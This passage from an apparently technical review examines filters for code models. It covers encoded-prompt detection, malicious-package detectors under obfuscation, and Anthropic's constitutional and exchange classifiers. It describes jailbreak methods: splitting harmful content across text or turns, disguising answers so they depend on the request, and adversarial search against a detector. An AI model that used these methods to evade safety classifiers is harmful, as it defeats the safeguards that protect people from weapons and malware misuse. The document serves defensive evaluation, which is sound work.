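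| Tokeniser | Threshold | Accuracy, all prompts | Accuracy, Base64 and originals | Estimated false positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 2.69 | 99.8% | 99.6% | 0.8% |
| GPT-4o | 2.92 | 99.8% | 99.6% | 0.8% |
| Llama 3.2 | 2.71 | 99.9% | 99.8% | 0.4% |
| Gemma 3 | 2.81 | 99.7% | 99.4% | 1.2% |

Zychlinski and Kainan do not publish false positive rates, but their other figures allow an estimate. For each tokeniser, accuracy was the same for Base64, binary, the Caesar cipher and leetspeak, which would be an odd coincidence if the test missed some prompts of each kind. More likely, it caught practically all the encoded prompts and wrongly flagged the same ordinary prompts each time. Half the prompts in each of these comparisons were ordinary, so the false positive rate is twice the error rate. At a false positive rate of 0.8%, if 1 prompt in 10,000 were encoded, only about 1 flag in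 80 would be correct.

The paper describes no separate test set, so the thresholds come from the same prompts as the results. Fitting a single number to so many prompts probably inflated the scores only slightly. The test's performance on other kinds of text is more uncertain.

An encoded passage inside a long ordinary request might not lower the overall average enough for the test to detect it. The researchers also apply the test to a five-token window that moves through the text one token at a time. This can locate a short encoded passage, since the test works on texts of only about three tokens. But each window adds another chance of a false alarm. If each of the 20 separate windows in a harmless 100-token prompt had a 0.8% chance of a false alarm, the prompt would trigger at least one about 15% of the time. The paper illustrates the window with an example but gives no error rate for it.

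The test also misclassifies Chinese and Arabic as encoded text, because their words contain fewer characters per token. To distinguish these languages from encoded text, the researchers run a second tokeniser, from GPT-2. It splits many Chinese and Arabic characters into fragments that each decode to a placeholder symbol, so the total length of the decoded tokens is greater than that of the original text. For English and the five encodings, the two lengths are equal. The researchers did not test encoded Chinese or Arabic.

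#### Source code and legitimate encoded data

None of the test sets consisted of source code, which has shorter tokens than prose. A tokeniser that separates digits from spaces cuts `return n * 2` into `return`, ` n`, ` *`, a space and `2`. Those five tokens average 2.4 characters each, which is below all four thresholds. Longer programs average more characters per token. In the *Proxy Compression* experiments described earlier, one token covered 3.7 bytes of code. That figure is above the thresholds but closer to them than the English passage's 4.8, and it came from a different tokeniser. A filter with a five-token window would probably flag many ordinary lines of code.

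Much harmless code also contains text that really is encoded. Web pages often include small images as Base64, and programs contain certificates, file hashes and test data. Developers also minify JavaScript, removing spaces and shortening names so that pages load faster, and the result may have short tokens throughout. Flagging all of this would repeat the mistake of the three antivirus products that treated obfuscation as proof of harm.

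The test is therefore more useful for deciding what to decode than what to block. A false alarm then uses only a little extra computing time. Developers can also set a separate threshold for each programming language, based on harmless code similar to what their users write, and treat minified files as a separate group.

### When decoding fails

A filter can decode only the schemes that its builders anticipated, unless it runs the program. Running programs can be slow. Li, Zhang and colleagues allowed each script up to two minutes, which is too long for a model that answers while the user watches. A practical compromise is to use fast decoders on all programs and run only those that still look suspicious, isolated from other systems.

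A filter sometimes lacks the key it needs to decode a text. Li, Chen and colleagues could decode the encrypted scripts in their test because the scripts contained their own keys. They note that a script can instead depend on a value that exists only on one machine or at a particular time, and that analysis before the script runs cannot recover the text without that value. For a model's output, the key may be in the request, so the filter has to read both together (see the section on classifiers that read the whole conversation). Even with unlimited computing time, a filter could not decode everything (see the section on what no filter can decide).

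Incorrect decoding also causes errors. Suppose a filter decodes a one-megabyte image from Base64 and searches the bytes for "cat" in any mixture of capitals. Three bytes can take about 16.8 million values, eight of which spell the word. If the image's bytes are effectively random, the filter has about a 38% chance of finding "cat" by coincidence. The filter should first identify the type of the decoded data and search only the text. It should also keep the original, in case a mistaken decoding turns readable code into nonsense.

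If the filter still can't read a piece of data, it cannot assess the contents, but blocking every such program would stop people from embedding images. The surrounding code often shows how the program uses the data. Displaying the decoded bytes as a picture is little cause for concern, but a program that runs them as code warrants a closer check.

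## Judging code by what it does

A behaviour-level filter judges a program by what it would do when run. Renaming a variable or encoding a string does not change that behaviour, so such a filter should come closer to meeting the robustness condition than one that reads only the program's text.

A filter that judges code by its behaviour still has to work from an approximation, because no filter can determine the behaviour of every program (see the section on what no filter can decide). It can use a summary derived from the program's text or a record of a trial run.

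Most of the evidence comes from package registries, which are public collections of reusable code such as PyPI for Python and npm for JavaScript. Anyone can upload a package, and attackers upload malicious ones hoping programmers will install them. Detectors for these packages are similar to content filters for code, but differ in some important ways.

### From a call to a description

A program can do little damage without making calls that act outside the program itself, such as to write a file or contact another machine. *Bridging Expert Reasoning and LLM Detection* (Guo, Song and colleagues, 2026) tests a detector called IntelGuard on both registries. IntelGuard starts from a list of such calls, covering networks, files, processes, system information, and encryption and encoding. It finds each listed call in a package, works backwards to the code that leads up to it, has a language model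 describe that code in words and then judges the result.

The backward step is called program slicing. A slice contains every statement that can affect a chosen call, as in this harmless program:

```python
name = input("Name: ")          # 1
width = 40                      # 2
greeting = "Hello, " + name     # 3
print("=" * width)              # 4
if name:                        # 5
    path = "greeting.txt"       # 6
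    with open(path, "w") as f:  # 7
        f.write(greeting)       # 8
```

Line 8 writes to a file, so the slicer starts there and works backwards. Line 8 uses `f` from line 7 and `greeting` from line 3, and those lines use `path` from line 6 and `name` from line 1. Line 8 runs only if the condition on line 5 holds, so the slice is lines 1, 3, 5, 6, 7 and 8. The slicer leaves out lines 2 and 4 because they only draw a line on the screen.

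To define this exactly, write $t \to s$ if statement $t$ supplies a value that $s$ uses or helps decide whether $s$ runs. The slice $S(c)$ of a call $c$ is then the smallest set of statements for which

$$c \in S(c), \quad \text{and if } s \in S(c) \text{ and } t \to s, \text{ then } t \in S(c).$$

Slicing should help against padding, such as the harmless lines that defeated two PowerShell classifiers in the previous section. It also removes comments, unless the builders choose to keep them, and would remove the reassuring notices that Cloudflare found. But the slicer must first find the call, and IntelGuard relies on a call graph, a map of which functions call which. That map may omit a function that the program looks up by a string while running.

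A language model might describe the slice above as "asks for a name and, if it gets one, writes a greeting to a file". The description would be much the same if the variables were called `v0` and `v1`. In one of IntelGuard's examples, two pieces of code that differed in a variable name had a code similarity of 0.42 but a description similarity of 0.93.

IntelGuard uses both scores to search a library of known attacks, which Guo and colleagues compiled from 4,420 web pages where security companies explain why a piece of code is malicious. The search ranks entries by

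$$\text{similarity} = 0.5 \times \text{code similarity} + 0.5 \times \text{description similarity},$$

which gives 0.675 in the example. The team says the design gives priority to behaviour, but the weights are equal, and the code half accounts for nearly all of the drop from a perfect score of 1. A language model then receives the slice, its description and the closest known attacks with their explanations, and decides whether the slice is malicious.

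The filter blocks a whole package if it judges any one slice malicious. This rule improves recall, but the chance of a false alarm grows with the number of slices, as it does with the number of windows in the characters-per-token test. If each slice independently had a 0.1% chance of a false alarm, the filter would block about 5% of harmless packages with 50 slices.

### IntelGuard on obfuscated packages

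Guo and colleagues tested IntelGuard and 14 other detector configurations on 1,000 malicious and 1,000 benign Python packages. They also obfuscated another 1,041 malicious and 1,019 benign packages with a public tool that renames variables, rearranges control flow and encodes strings.

Four of the competitors show how differently detectors can respond. GuardDog, from the monitoring company Datadog, applies fixed rules. SocketAI uses language models to analyse each file in three stages. MalGuard-SVM and SAP-RF are conventional classifiers trained on numerical features of the code. In the table, the first figure in each cell is for ordinary packages and the second is for obfuscated ones. Most of the false positive rates are calculated here from the published precision and recall.

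| Detector | Accuracy | Recall | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| IntelGuard | 99.00% → 96.50% | 98.5% → 97.3% | 0.5% → 4.3% |
| GuardDog | 87.30% → 88.11% | 82.2% → 78.8% | 7.6% → 2.4% |
| SocketAI | 90.30% → 84.13% | 87.1% → 87.4% | 6.5% → 19.2% |
| MalGuard-SVM | 94.75% → 85.44% | 89.6% → 71.6% | 0.1% → 0.4% |
| SAP-RF | 88.95% → 65.78% | 79.3% → 46.9% | 1.4% → 14.9% |

The obfuscated set contains additional packages, not rewritten copies of those in the first set, so some of the change may come from differences between the packages.

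IntelGuard had the highest accuracy on both sets. Its recall barely changed, but its false positive rate rose almost ninefold, which the accuracy figure doesn't show. How much this matters depends on how common obfuscation is among harmless packages. If 1% of them were obfuscated, the overall false positive rate would rise only from 0.50% to about 0.54%.

GuardDog's accuracy rose slightly under obfuscation, so it is too simple to say that obfuscation defeats rules but not language models. It missed somewhat more malicious packages but wrongly flagged far fewer harmless ones, perhaps because encoding the strings also hid harmless web addresses that its rules treat as suspicious.

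SocketAI caught the same share of malicious packages as before, so its entire loss came from false alarms. MalGuard-SVM's loss came from missing more malicious packages, and SAP-RF got worse on both counts. One of SAP-RF's features is the randomness of identifier names. The obfuscation tool replaces names with random 32-character strings, so even ordinary packages fall well outside the range in its training data.

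The paper contradicts itself about Bandit4Mal, another rule-based tool, whose accuracy rose from 28.65% to 54.76%. It attributes the rise to false positives that "explode" from 11.44% to 55.45%, but more false positives would normally lower accuracy. Elsewhere it reports, in both its text and its tables, that Bandit4Mal wrongly flagged 906 of the 1,000 ordinary benign packages. The false positive rate therefore fell from about 91% to 55%, and the tool was close to useless in both tests.

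### Language models with and without a library

The same team asked two OpenAI models to judge the packages without the library of attacks. GPT-4o-mini reached 96.99% accuracy on ordinary packages. On obfuscated ones, its accuracy fell to 52.82%, little better than chance, and it missed 84.86% of the malicious packages. GPT-4o made the opposite mistake and flagged 62.12% of the obfuscated benign packages. Two models from the same company and year can evidently err in opposite directions on the same code, so a builder can't assume that a language model's errors will be false alarms rather than missed malicious packages.

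Guo and colleagues credit the library with reducing the number of missed packages from 880 to 28. But IntelGuard uses GPT-4.1-mini, a newer model than either of these, so the library may not account for the whole reduction.

PyGuard, a detector described in *Cutting the Gordian Knot* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2026), provides a cleaner comparison. To build it, the researchers ran four older rule-based tools on 18,137 packages and collected the code that the tools had flagged, rightly or wrongly, along with malicious code that they had missed. A language model turned each piece of code into a sequence of actions, such as "read a setting, start another program, read its output". The researchers then searched for short sequences that separated malicious from harmless code, and kept 304.

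Most of these patterns (278) occurred only in malicious code or only in harmless code. PyGuard immediately flags a new file that matches any malicious pattern and passes one that matches only harmless patterns. In uncertain cases, a language model classifies the file using similar examples of malicious and harmless code.

| Detector | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, obfuscated | Benign obfuscated packages flagged | Malicious obfuscated packages missed |
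|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 alone | 96.72% | 68.58% | 637 of 1,019 | 13 of 1,050 |
| GPT-4.1-mini with patterns | 99.51% | 97.65% | 36 of 1,019 | 12 of 1,050 |
| GPT-4.1 with patterns (PyGuard) | 99.50% | 98.28% | 25 of 1,019 | 10 of 1,050 |

The first and last rows use the same model, and the patterns make a very large difference. On its own, GPT-4.1 caught nearly all the malicious packages, but it did so by flagging most obfuscated packages, malicious or not. The smaller model with patterns easily beat the larger model without them.

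These results do not independently confirm IntelGuard's. Wenbo Guo is the first author of both papers, both teams used the same obfuscation tool, and SocketAI has the same recall, 87.42%, in both obfuscation tests. The two tests probably used much the same packages.

PyGuard's designers say a match with one of the 278 patterns gives complete confidence in the classification. That is true only of the examples they searched, since a pattern needed as few as two supporting sequences. An attack made up of actions that had appeared only in harmless code would pass without further checks.

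Turning code into words also introduces errors. Three experts compared 500 pieces of code with the actions the model had extracted. Of 3,608 actions, 174 were invented and two were mislabelled, but the experts found none missing. For a filter, invented actions are probably less dangerous than missing ones, because they are more likely to cause a false alarm than to hide an attack. However, they add to the problem these detectors already have with harmless obfuscated code.

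### Training on altered packages

The obfuscation tool in these tests did not tailor its changes to any particular detector. *One Detector Fits All* (Montaruli, Compagna and colleagues, 2025) describes a harder test, in which a program altered malicious packages while keeping them working, and used a detector's score for each version to search for the one that scored lowest. The two tests differ in much the same way as the random and worst-case segmentations in the section on tokens.

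Their own detector uses XGBoost, which combines many simple decision trees. Its inputs include counts of 215 sensitive calls and of five call sequences that often indicate an attack. They also trained a version on both ordinary and altered packages, which is called adversarial training. The table gives each detector's recall at a 1% false positive rate.

| Detector | Ordinary packages | Altered packages |
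|---|---|---|
| GuardDog | 6.63% | 1.00% |
| Decision tree | 69.14% | 4.60% |
| Random forest | 90.54% | 12.10% |
| XGBoost | 95.27% | 24.30% |
| XGBoost with adversarial training | 95.64% | 86.81% |

GuardDog caught 82.2% in the IntelGuard test but only 6.63% in the test by Montaruli and colleagues. The tests used different packages, and GuardDog wrongly flagged 7.6% of benign packages in the IntelGuard test, whereas Montaruli and colleagues allowed it only 1%. Its apparent stability under obfuscation therefore depends on how many false alarms the user will accept and on whether anyone has adapted the code to the detector.

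Counting calls and call sequences did not by itself make XGBoost robust, although these features describe behaviour more closely than names do. The detector still has to recognise the calls in the text. Adversarial training recovered most of the loss without reducing recall on ordinary packages. The researchers generated new altered packages to test the retrained detector, so it could not have succeeded simply by memorising its training examples. However, they used the same kinds of alteration as in training, so its performance against new kinds is unknown.

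#### Results on new uploads

The gain was much smaller on real uploads. Over 80 days in late 2024, the team ran its detectors on 122,398 new PyPI releases, of which 354 were malicious. At a false positive rate of 1%, the ordinary version found 242 of these and the adversarially trained version found 246. The second found six more obfuscated packages but two fewer unobfuscated ones.

Even this difference needs some caution, because the researchers chose the detector for its results on these same uploads. They tried adding from 10% to 100% of the altered packages to the training data, in steps of 10, and only the 20% version did better than ordinary training. Using all the altered packages reduced the number of malicious packages found to 146. However, the advantage persisted on 91,949 later releases from spring 2025, where the adversarially trained detector found 153 of 216 malicious packages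 and the ordinary one found 147. When both had also been trained on the 2024 uploads, the adversarially trained detector found 180 and the ordinary one 167.

Recall on the 2024 uploads was about 69%, compared with 95% in the laboratory. Training on fresh, more realistic data helped at least as much as training on altered packages. Attackers at the time made fairly modest efforts to hide their code. In a close analysis of 92 malicious packages from 2025, the team found obfuscation in 40, all of which used an encoding from the Base64 family. A decoding step like the one described in the previous section would have suited these packages well.

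The later uploads also show the effect of the base rate, since only about 1 in 425 was malicious:

| Allowed false positive rate | Malicious packages found, of 216 | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 196 | 9,152 | 2.1% |
| 1% | 180 | 781 | 18.7% |
| 0.1% | 92 | 81 | 53.2% |

PyPI's maintainers have said they can spend about 20 minutes a week on such alarms, and they abandoned an earlier scanning project because it produced too many. The strictest setting would fit within that time, at about two false alarms a day, but it misses more than half of the malicious packages. A company that uses a few hundred packages can choose the loosest setting, which produced 46 false alarms in 37 days in a trial at a large software company.

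### Can language models still read obfuscated code?

A model may misjudge an obfuscated package because it failed to work out what the code does, or because it worked that out but still flagged the code for its appearance. Two studies of other tasks help to separate these explanations.

Wen, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness and Trade-offs for Code LLMs on Protected Code*, asked seven models to translate short functions from four languages into Python and ran the translations against tests. They altered the functions in five ways, including renaming and inserting branches that never run. A correct translation must reproduce the function's behaviour, so this is a reasonable test of understanding.

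| Model | Original functions | Obfuscated functions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 92.9% | 90.0% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 88.3% | 90.5% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 | 76.5% | 73.0% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | 71.8% | 59.6% |
| CodeLlama-7B | 57.1% | 48.9% |

GPT-4.1 lost only three points here, but without PyGuard's patterns it called 62.5% of obfuscated harmless packages malicious. The tasks and the obfuscation differed, and a package is much longer than a function. Even so, the contrast suggests that GPT-4.1 had more trouble deciding what obfuscation implies than reading the code. A filter's instructions and examples may correct that, which fits the effect of PyGuard's patterns. However, the functions came from a well-known benchmark, so the models may have recognised some from training.

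As a remedy, the same study tested having the model restore the code to a readable form before working on it. For six of the seven models, this left accuracy unchanged or reduced it. With GPT-4.1, restoration led to correct translations for 69.8% of the functions that the model could otherwise translate only in their original form. It also caused errors in 8.4% of the functions that the model had translated correctly in both forms, a far larger group. The decoders in the previous section follow exact rules, whereas a model's restoration is a guess, so checking the code as submitted, as well as the restored version, matters even more here.

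Finding flaws is a harder test of how well a model reads code. In *A Systematic Study of Code Obfuscation Against LLM-based Vulnerability Detection*, Li, Li and colleagues (2025) applied 19 kinds of obfuscation to 565 flawed programs in four languages and gave the altered programs to 15 models. They used GPT-4o to make the changes, so a few programs may have behaved differently afterwards. They counted a detection only if the model named the right type of flaw.

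| Programs | Flaws found only before obfuscation | Flaws found only after obfuscation |
|---|---|---|
| Solidity | 10.7% | 8.1% |
| C++ | 9.2% | 6.4% |
| C | 8.4% | 7.1% |
| Python | 7.5% | 6.7% |

Obfuscation changed many individual verdicts but left the totals fairly similar. The researchers suggest that it sometimes removes misleading clues and makes the model focus more on the operations. Some of the changes in both directions may be instability, since a model that is uncertain about a flaw can change its verdict after any edit. A filter may therefore miss more of the harmful programs it used to catch than a small fall in average recall suggests.

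Translating a program into instructions for a small interpreter bundled with it was the most damaging change, defeating detection in up to about 80% of cases on the C and C++ programs. Mixing in a second programming language came next, at around 75%. Renaming and reformatting had much less effect.

When Li and colleagues accepted a report of any type of flaw, obfuscation rarely lowered the scores. One model's detection rate on C programs rose from 39% to 80% after renaming. They took this as evidence that models can still judge whether code is flawed after it has been obfuscated. However, every program they scored contained a flaw, so a model that became more likely to flag any obfuscated code would produce the same result. GPT-4.1's false alarms in the PyGuard test make that explanation quite likely.

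The paper also tests two coding agents, GitHub Copilot with GPT-5 and OpenAI's Codex, on 40 programs chosen because obfuscation had strongly affected other models. The agents generally found more flaws than the plain models, both before and after obfuscation. The paper contradicts itself about their robustness, describing them in one place as substantially more robust than the plain models and in another as affected to an almost identical extent. None of the models in these studies is among the strongest available in late 2026, so the size of the losses needs measuring again.

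### Running the code in a sandbox

A sandbox is an isolated environment in which a company can run a program and record its actions. The filter then does not have to infer the program's behaviour, and the record can reveal things that are not in the program's text. PyGuard missed 19 malicious packages in its main test. Eight imported another package that contained the malicious code, six installed code from elsewhere while running, and five kept malicious code in non-Python files. A sandbox could in principle observe all three kinds of behaviour, but only if the company lets the program download the files it requests, which makes the isolation harder to maintain.

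A trial run shows what happened on that occasion and nothing else:

```python
from datetime import date

if date.today().month == 12:
    print("Season's greetings")
```

A sandbox that runs this program in June records no greeting. Someone who reads the text sees both the greeting and the condition, and a slice that starts from the `print` call would include both. Guo and colleagues note that attackers also write code that behaves differently when it detects an analysis environment. A filter that reads the text can treat such a check as evidence of malicious code, although harmless programs also check their environment, for instance to find out whether an automatic build service is running them.

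The IntelGuard experiment includes a small comparison of the two approaches using Packj, a package-vetting tool that can either analyse a program's text or trace the program as it runs. On 2,027 npm packages, Packj's accuracy was 57.38% with text analysis and 66.21% with tracing. Tracing also cut the false positive rate from about 85% to 65%, but recall fell from 98.7% to 96.4%. GuardDog, which only reads the text, reached 94.38% accuracy on the same packages. Tracing gave Packj better information, but Packj's rule for classifying packages was too poor to make much use of it. Results from one tool are too little evidence to rank the two approaches in general.

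Reading code is generally faster than running it. The XGBoost detector needs a few hundred milliseconds per package, and its designers consider running the code too complex for checking uploads as they arrive, though they hope to add some information from trial runs later. IntelGuard also reads code but is slower, taking about 5 seconds per package when it monitored PyPI in 2025 and 29 seconds in the laboratory test.

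A coding agent has to run its code somewhere, often on the company's own machines, so recording the run adds little extra work. A monitor can also stop an action before it takes effect (the section on what no filter can decide covers the limits of this). Code in a chat answer is harder to run because it may lack its data, its libraries or the rest of the program.

### From packages to a model's answers

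None of these experiments tested a filter on a code model's output, so their relevance has to be inferred. Some of the methods should transfer well. A typical answer is much shorter than a package and has fewer sensitive calls, so there are fewer chances for false alarms. Code models also tend to choose informative names unless the user asks for something else, so the results on ordinary code are a fair starting point.

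Package detectors and filters for chat answers differ most in what counts as suspicious. Package detectors look for behaviour that contradicts a package's purpose, such as a charting library that gives a stranger control of the computer. Guo and colleagues analysed 7,889 expert explanations from their library and found that 58% relied on such a contradiction. Another 30% concerned actions in the wrong context or at the wrong time, such as a download during installation. A chat answer usually has no installation step, and ransomware written at a user's request does what the user wanted. The filter then has to judge the behaviour itself, and an accurate description of a dual-use program doesn't settle whether it is acceptable.

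Checking whether the code's behaviour contradicts the request would still help with the cases in *Scam2Prompt*, where ordinary requests produced code that called scam addresses.

An answer may also be only a fragment of a program. A user can ask for a function that transforms some data, then write the lines that open the files and send the results themselves. The function may contain no sensitive call, so a slicer would have no starting point. Package detectors rarely face this problem because a malicious package has to work once someone installs it.

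The vulnerability studies apply less directly to content filters. They show how well models read altered code, but they test for accidental flaws rather than harmful purpose, and ransomware can be free of security flaws. Their most useful finding for filters is that verdicts on individual programs can change even when the average result hardly does.

Rewording a request after each refusal is more like the search by Montaruli and colleagues than a single pass through an obfuscation tool. That search used the detector's score, while a user normally learns only whether the filter blocked the answer, so it probably overstates what most people could achieve. A test with a standard tool probably understates it. Builders can run both tests on their own collection of answers, and they should alter the harmless programs as well as the harmful ones. If the harmless programs had been left out, GPT-4.1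 would have looked like an excellent detector of obfuscated malware, because it missed only 13 of 1,050.

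## Classifiers that read the whole conversation

A code model often returns only part of a program, and the rest may be in the user's request. Suppose a model answers with these two lines:

```python
for path in paths:
    process(path)
```

The code in the answer runs the user's `process` function on each file in a list, so it could count the words in each file or delete every file, depending on what `process` does. Deleting them all may be what someone clearing out old logs needs. A filter that reads only the answer receives the same text whether `process` counts words or deletes files.

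An output classifier computes a verdict $F(y)$ from the answer $y$ alone, so it gives $y$ the same verdict in every conversation. If $y$ is harmful after one request and harmless after another, one of those verdicts must be wrong, and better training can't change that. An input classifier computes $F(x)$ from the request $x$ before the answer exists, so it has to predict what the model will write. A service can run both, but each uses only half of the conversation. An exchange classifier computes $F(x, y)$, so it can give the same answer different verdicts after different requests.

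### Anthropic's first design

In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) combined an input classifier with an output classifier. They started from a "constitution", a list of plain-language rules about what to allow and what to block. For chemical weapons, the rules allow explanations of school chemistry and forbid help with acquiring restricted chemicals. A language model wrote example requests and answers for each rule. The team translated and reworded these to add variety, then trained the classifiers on them.

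After every token, the output classifier gives a score that estimates whether the complete answer will be harmful. The service stops the answer once the score passes a threshold.

Anthropic invited 405 people to search an early version for a universal jailbreak, a single method that gets past the safeguards on most questions in a field. After more than 3,000 estimated hours, nobody had obtained answers to all ten test questions at even half the detail of an unguarded model. However, that version refused far too many harmless requests. A later version raised the refusal rate on real traffic by only 0.38 percentage points and needed 23.7% more computation. In an automated test, it stopped over 95% of jailbreak attempts, compared with 14% for the model without classifiers.

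One apparent success came from a programming error that let participants receive up to 128 more tokens after the output classifier had flagged an answer. For a code model, that could be around ten lines.

### The exchange classifier

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports two weaknesses in this design. An attacker can split harmful content into pieces and spread them through a longer text. An attacker can also have the model disguise its answer, sometimes so thoroughly that the answer makes sense only when read with the request. Decoding known encodings helps with some disguises but not with those whose key is in the request.

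The researchers replaced both classifiers with one exchange classifier. It first judges the request alone, then judges the request and the answer so far after each batch of tokens. The service stores its calculations for the request so it doesn't repeat them for each batch. The researchers needed no special training method and just gave their input classifier the answer as well as the request. The larger model now had to read every answer, so the safeguards used about 50% more computing than before.

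To compare the designs, Anthropic paid people to seek answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An attack counted as a high-risk vulnerability if it got answers to more than five of the questions, each at least half as detailed as an unguarded model's. Participants found 13 vulnerabilities in 695,000 queries against the older design and two in 226,000 against the exchange classifier. Four of the 13 worked on all eight questions and took an average of 27 hours each to find. Only one attack on the exchange classifier worked on all eight, and it took 100 hours to find.

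Cunningham and colleagues describe this as 2.2 times fewer vulnerabilities per attempt, although their counts give 2.1. Only two of the 15 vulnerabilities were in the exchange classifier, but if the designs were equally robust and every query had the same chance of success, a count that low would still occur about a quarter of the time. The two systems also protected different models, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4, though the researchers doubt this mattered much. The argument from $F(y)$ and $F(x, y)$ is probably a better reason to prefer exchange classifiers than this experiment.

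### The two-stage cascade

To reduce the cost, the team used the two-stage arrangement mentioned earlier, in which only the second classifier can block. Let $r_1$ be the share of harmful exchanges that the first stage passes on, and $r_2$ the share of those that the second stage blocks. With $f_1$ and $f_2$ for the same shares of harmless exchanges,

$$\text{recall} = r_1 r_2, \qquad \text{false positive rate} = f_1 f_2.$$

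Suppose the first stage passes on 99% of harmful exchanges and 10% of harmless ones, and the second blocks 95% of the harmful exchanges it receives and 1% of the harmless ones. The cascade then has 94% recall and a false positive rate of 0.1%. The second stage cannot correct the first one's misses, so builders should set the first threshold low, as Cunningham and colleagues did.

In this system, the first classifier was about a third the size of the second, which read about 10% of the traffic. The first classifier therefore used about 77% of the computation. The cascade, newer models and more efficient software together cut the computation needed for the exchange classifier by a factor of 5.4.

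Participants found five high-risk vulnerabilities in 569,000 queries, almost the same rate as for the single-exchange classifier. None of the five worked on all eight questions. But experts outside the paid programme found universal jailbreaks for this version, using automated tools and considerable effort. The large paid programme had found none in the same system, which matters for interpreting the other results.

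### Probes on the model's activations

The first stage can be much cheaper if it reuses the activations that the protected model computes anyway. Cunningham and colleagues trained a linear probe, which multiplies each activation by a learned weight and adds up the results. If $\psi_t$ is the list of activations at token $t$, from all layers of the model, the probe's score and the resulting probability of harm are

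$$z_t = W^\top \psi_t + b, \qquad p_t = \sigma(z_t) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z_t}},$$

where $W$ contains the weights and $b$ is a constant. A score of 0 means a probability of 50%. For a model with 46 layers and 4,096 activations per layer, this takes about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion, or some 21,000 times as many.

A single token can produce a misleadingly high score, so during training the researchers averaged the scores over the last $M$ tokens:

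$$\bar z_t = \frac{1}{M} \sum_{k=0}^{M-1} z_{t-k}.$$

With $M = 4$ and scores of −3, −3, 5 and −3, the third token alone would give a 99% probability of harm, but the average is −1, which gives 27%. The team used a window of 16 tokens because shorter and longer windows worked less well. The deployed probe uses a running average that gives more weight to recent tokens and requires storing only one number.

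Training has a further difficulty. Each example has one label for the whole exchange, while the probe must give a score at every token. A harmful program and a harmless one may begin with the same imports, and ordinary training would push the probe towards 50% throughout that shared beginning. To avoid this, the researchers weighted the training error at each token by

$$w_t = \frac{e^{\bar z_t / \tau}}{\sum_{t'} e^{\bar z_{t'} / \tau}},$$

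with $\tau = 1$. If an exchange had only two scored positions, with averages of −3 and 2, the second would receive 99.3% of the weight. The probe can then call the beginning harmless at almost no cost, even when the exchange as a whole has a harmful label. It pays heavily for a confident alarm in a harmless exchange, which is appropriate because one alarm is enough to stop an answer.

The best probe let through roughly 1.4% of the attacks in a set of about 7,000 recorded jailbreak exchanges. It did better than the small first-stage classifier and nearly as well as the larger one, with all three set to refuse 0.1% of a public collection of chatbot conversations. However, it flagged harmless scientific requests more often, so filters with equal refusal rates on general conversation can still differ in a specialist field. Security programming is such a field, and a builder should measure false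 alarms there separately.

Combining the probe with the larger classifier worked better than using either alone or combining the two text classifiers. The text classifiers' scores agreed more closely with each other than with the probe's, so the probe was more likely to catch what they missed. The researchers chose the weights for each pair using the same data they reported results on, which slightly overstates how well the combinations work, but equal weights did almost as well.

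### The production system

The final version runs the probe on every exchange and sends about 5.5% of them to a text classifier. The final score for those exchanges is

$$z_{\text{final}} = 0.55\, z_{\text{probe}} + 0.45\, z_{\text{classifier}}.$$

Anthropic ran the system alongside Claude Sonnet 4.5 on real traffic from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026, and it flagged 0.05% of queries. Participants spent an estimated 1,736 hours attacking the system and found one high-risk vulnerability but no universal jailbreak.

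| Design | High-risk vulnerabilities | Queries | Per million queries | Relative cost | Refusals on real traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 18.7 | 100% | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 8.9 | 150% | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 5 | 569,000 | 8.8 | 27.8% | 0.036% |
| Probe and classifier | 1 | 198,000 | 5.1 | 3.5% | 0.050% |

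The reduction in compute is large and convincing, but the fall in refusals needs more careful interpretation. Cunningham and colleagues compare a refusal rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% that Sharma and colleagues reported. However, their own version of the older design had a rate of only 0.073%, so most of the improvement came before they adopted exchange classifiers. The final system also refuses slightly more than the two before it.

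One vulnerability is too few to rank the last design above the other two exchange designs. Together, the three had eight vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries. If they were no more robust than the older design, a result this favourable would occur less than 5% of the time, under the same simple assumption as before. But attempts by one person are not independent, and the team replaced four of the eight questions and changed the rewards before testing the last two designs. The evidence favours exchange classifiers but doesn't show how much better they are.

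Anthropic also ran the comparison on its own product. The company has good reasons to find its own weaknesses, and it chose to publish the experts' universal jailbreaks. Still, finding no universal jailbreak after 1,736 hours is only moderately reassuring, because the cascade had passed the same kind of test.

### What disguise costs the attacker

Disguising a conversation makes the task harder for the model, which has to interpret the request and then write in an unusual form. Cunningham and colleagues measured this with Claude Opus 4 on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions. Accuracy was 74.2% normally, but fell to 32.3% and 49% under two attacks that split the request and disguised the answer.

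Guessing scores about 25% on questions with four options. The first attack removed about 85% of the model's advantage over guessing, while the second removed about half. A filter that blocks only plain requests can therefore still reduce harm, because attackers have to disguise their requests in ways that make the model less capable. However, the difference between the two attacks suggests that people can find disguises that reduce capability less. Neither attack made the answer's meaning depend on the request, so the loss of capability from evading an exchange classifier is unknown.

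The loss might be greater for code, where one wrong character can stop a program from running. But a person can run a program, read the error message and ask for a correction, which is much harder with advice on chemistry. A test on programming problems would help settle this.

### From weapons questions to code

All these attacks concerned weapons knowledge, and the results are hard to transfer to code. Someone who wants to build a weapon needs reliable answers to many questions, so Anthropic concentrated on universal jailbreaks. With code, a single answer containing a working program may be enough to cause harm, but an attack that succeeded on only one of the eight questions did not count as a high-risk vulnerability.

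Conversations about code can also be long. The researchers cut the recorded exchanges in the probe experiments to 20,000 tokens, but a coding agent may read a whole codebase before it writes anything. A longer conversation has more places for the pieces of a split request and more ordinary code around them. In Cloudflare's experiment, ordinary code hid malicious lines from models.

MOCHA, the malicious-code prompt set, directly tests splitting a malicious task into a series of harmless-looking steps over several turns. Code models were especially vulnerable to this attack. Fine-tuning on MOCHA made models reject more malicious requests, including those in other test sets, while preserving their ability to write code.

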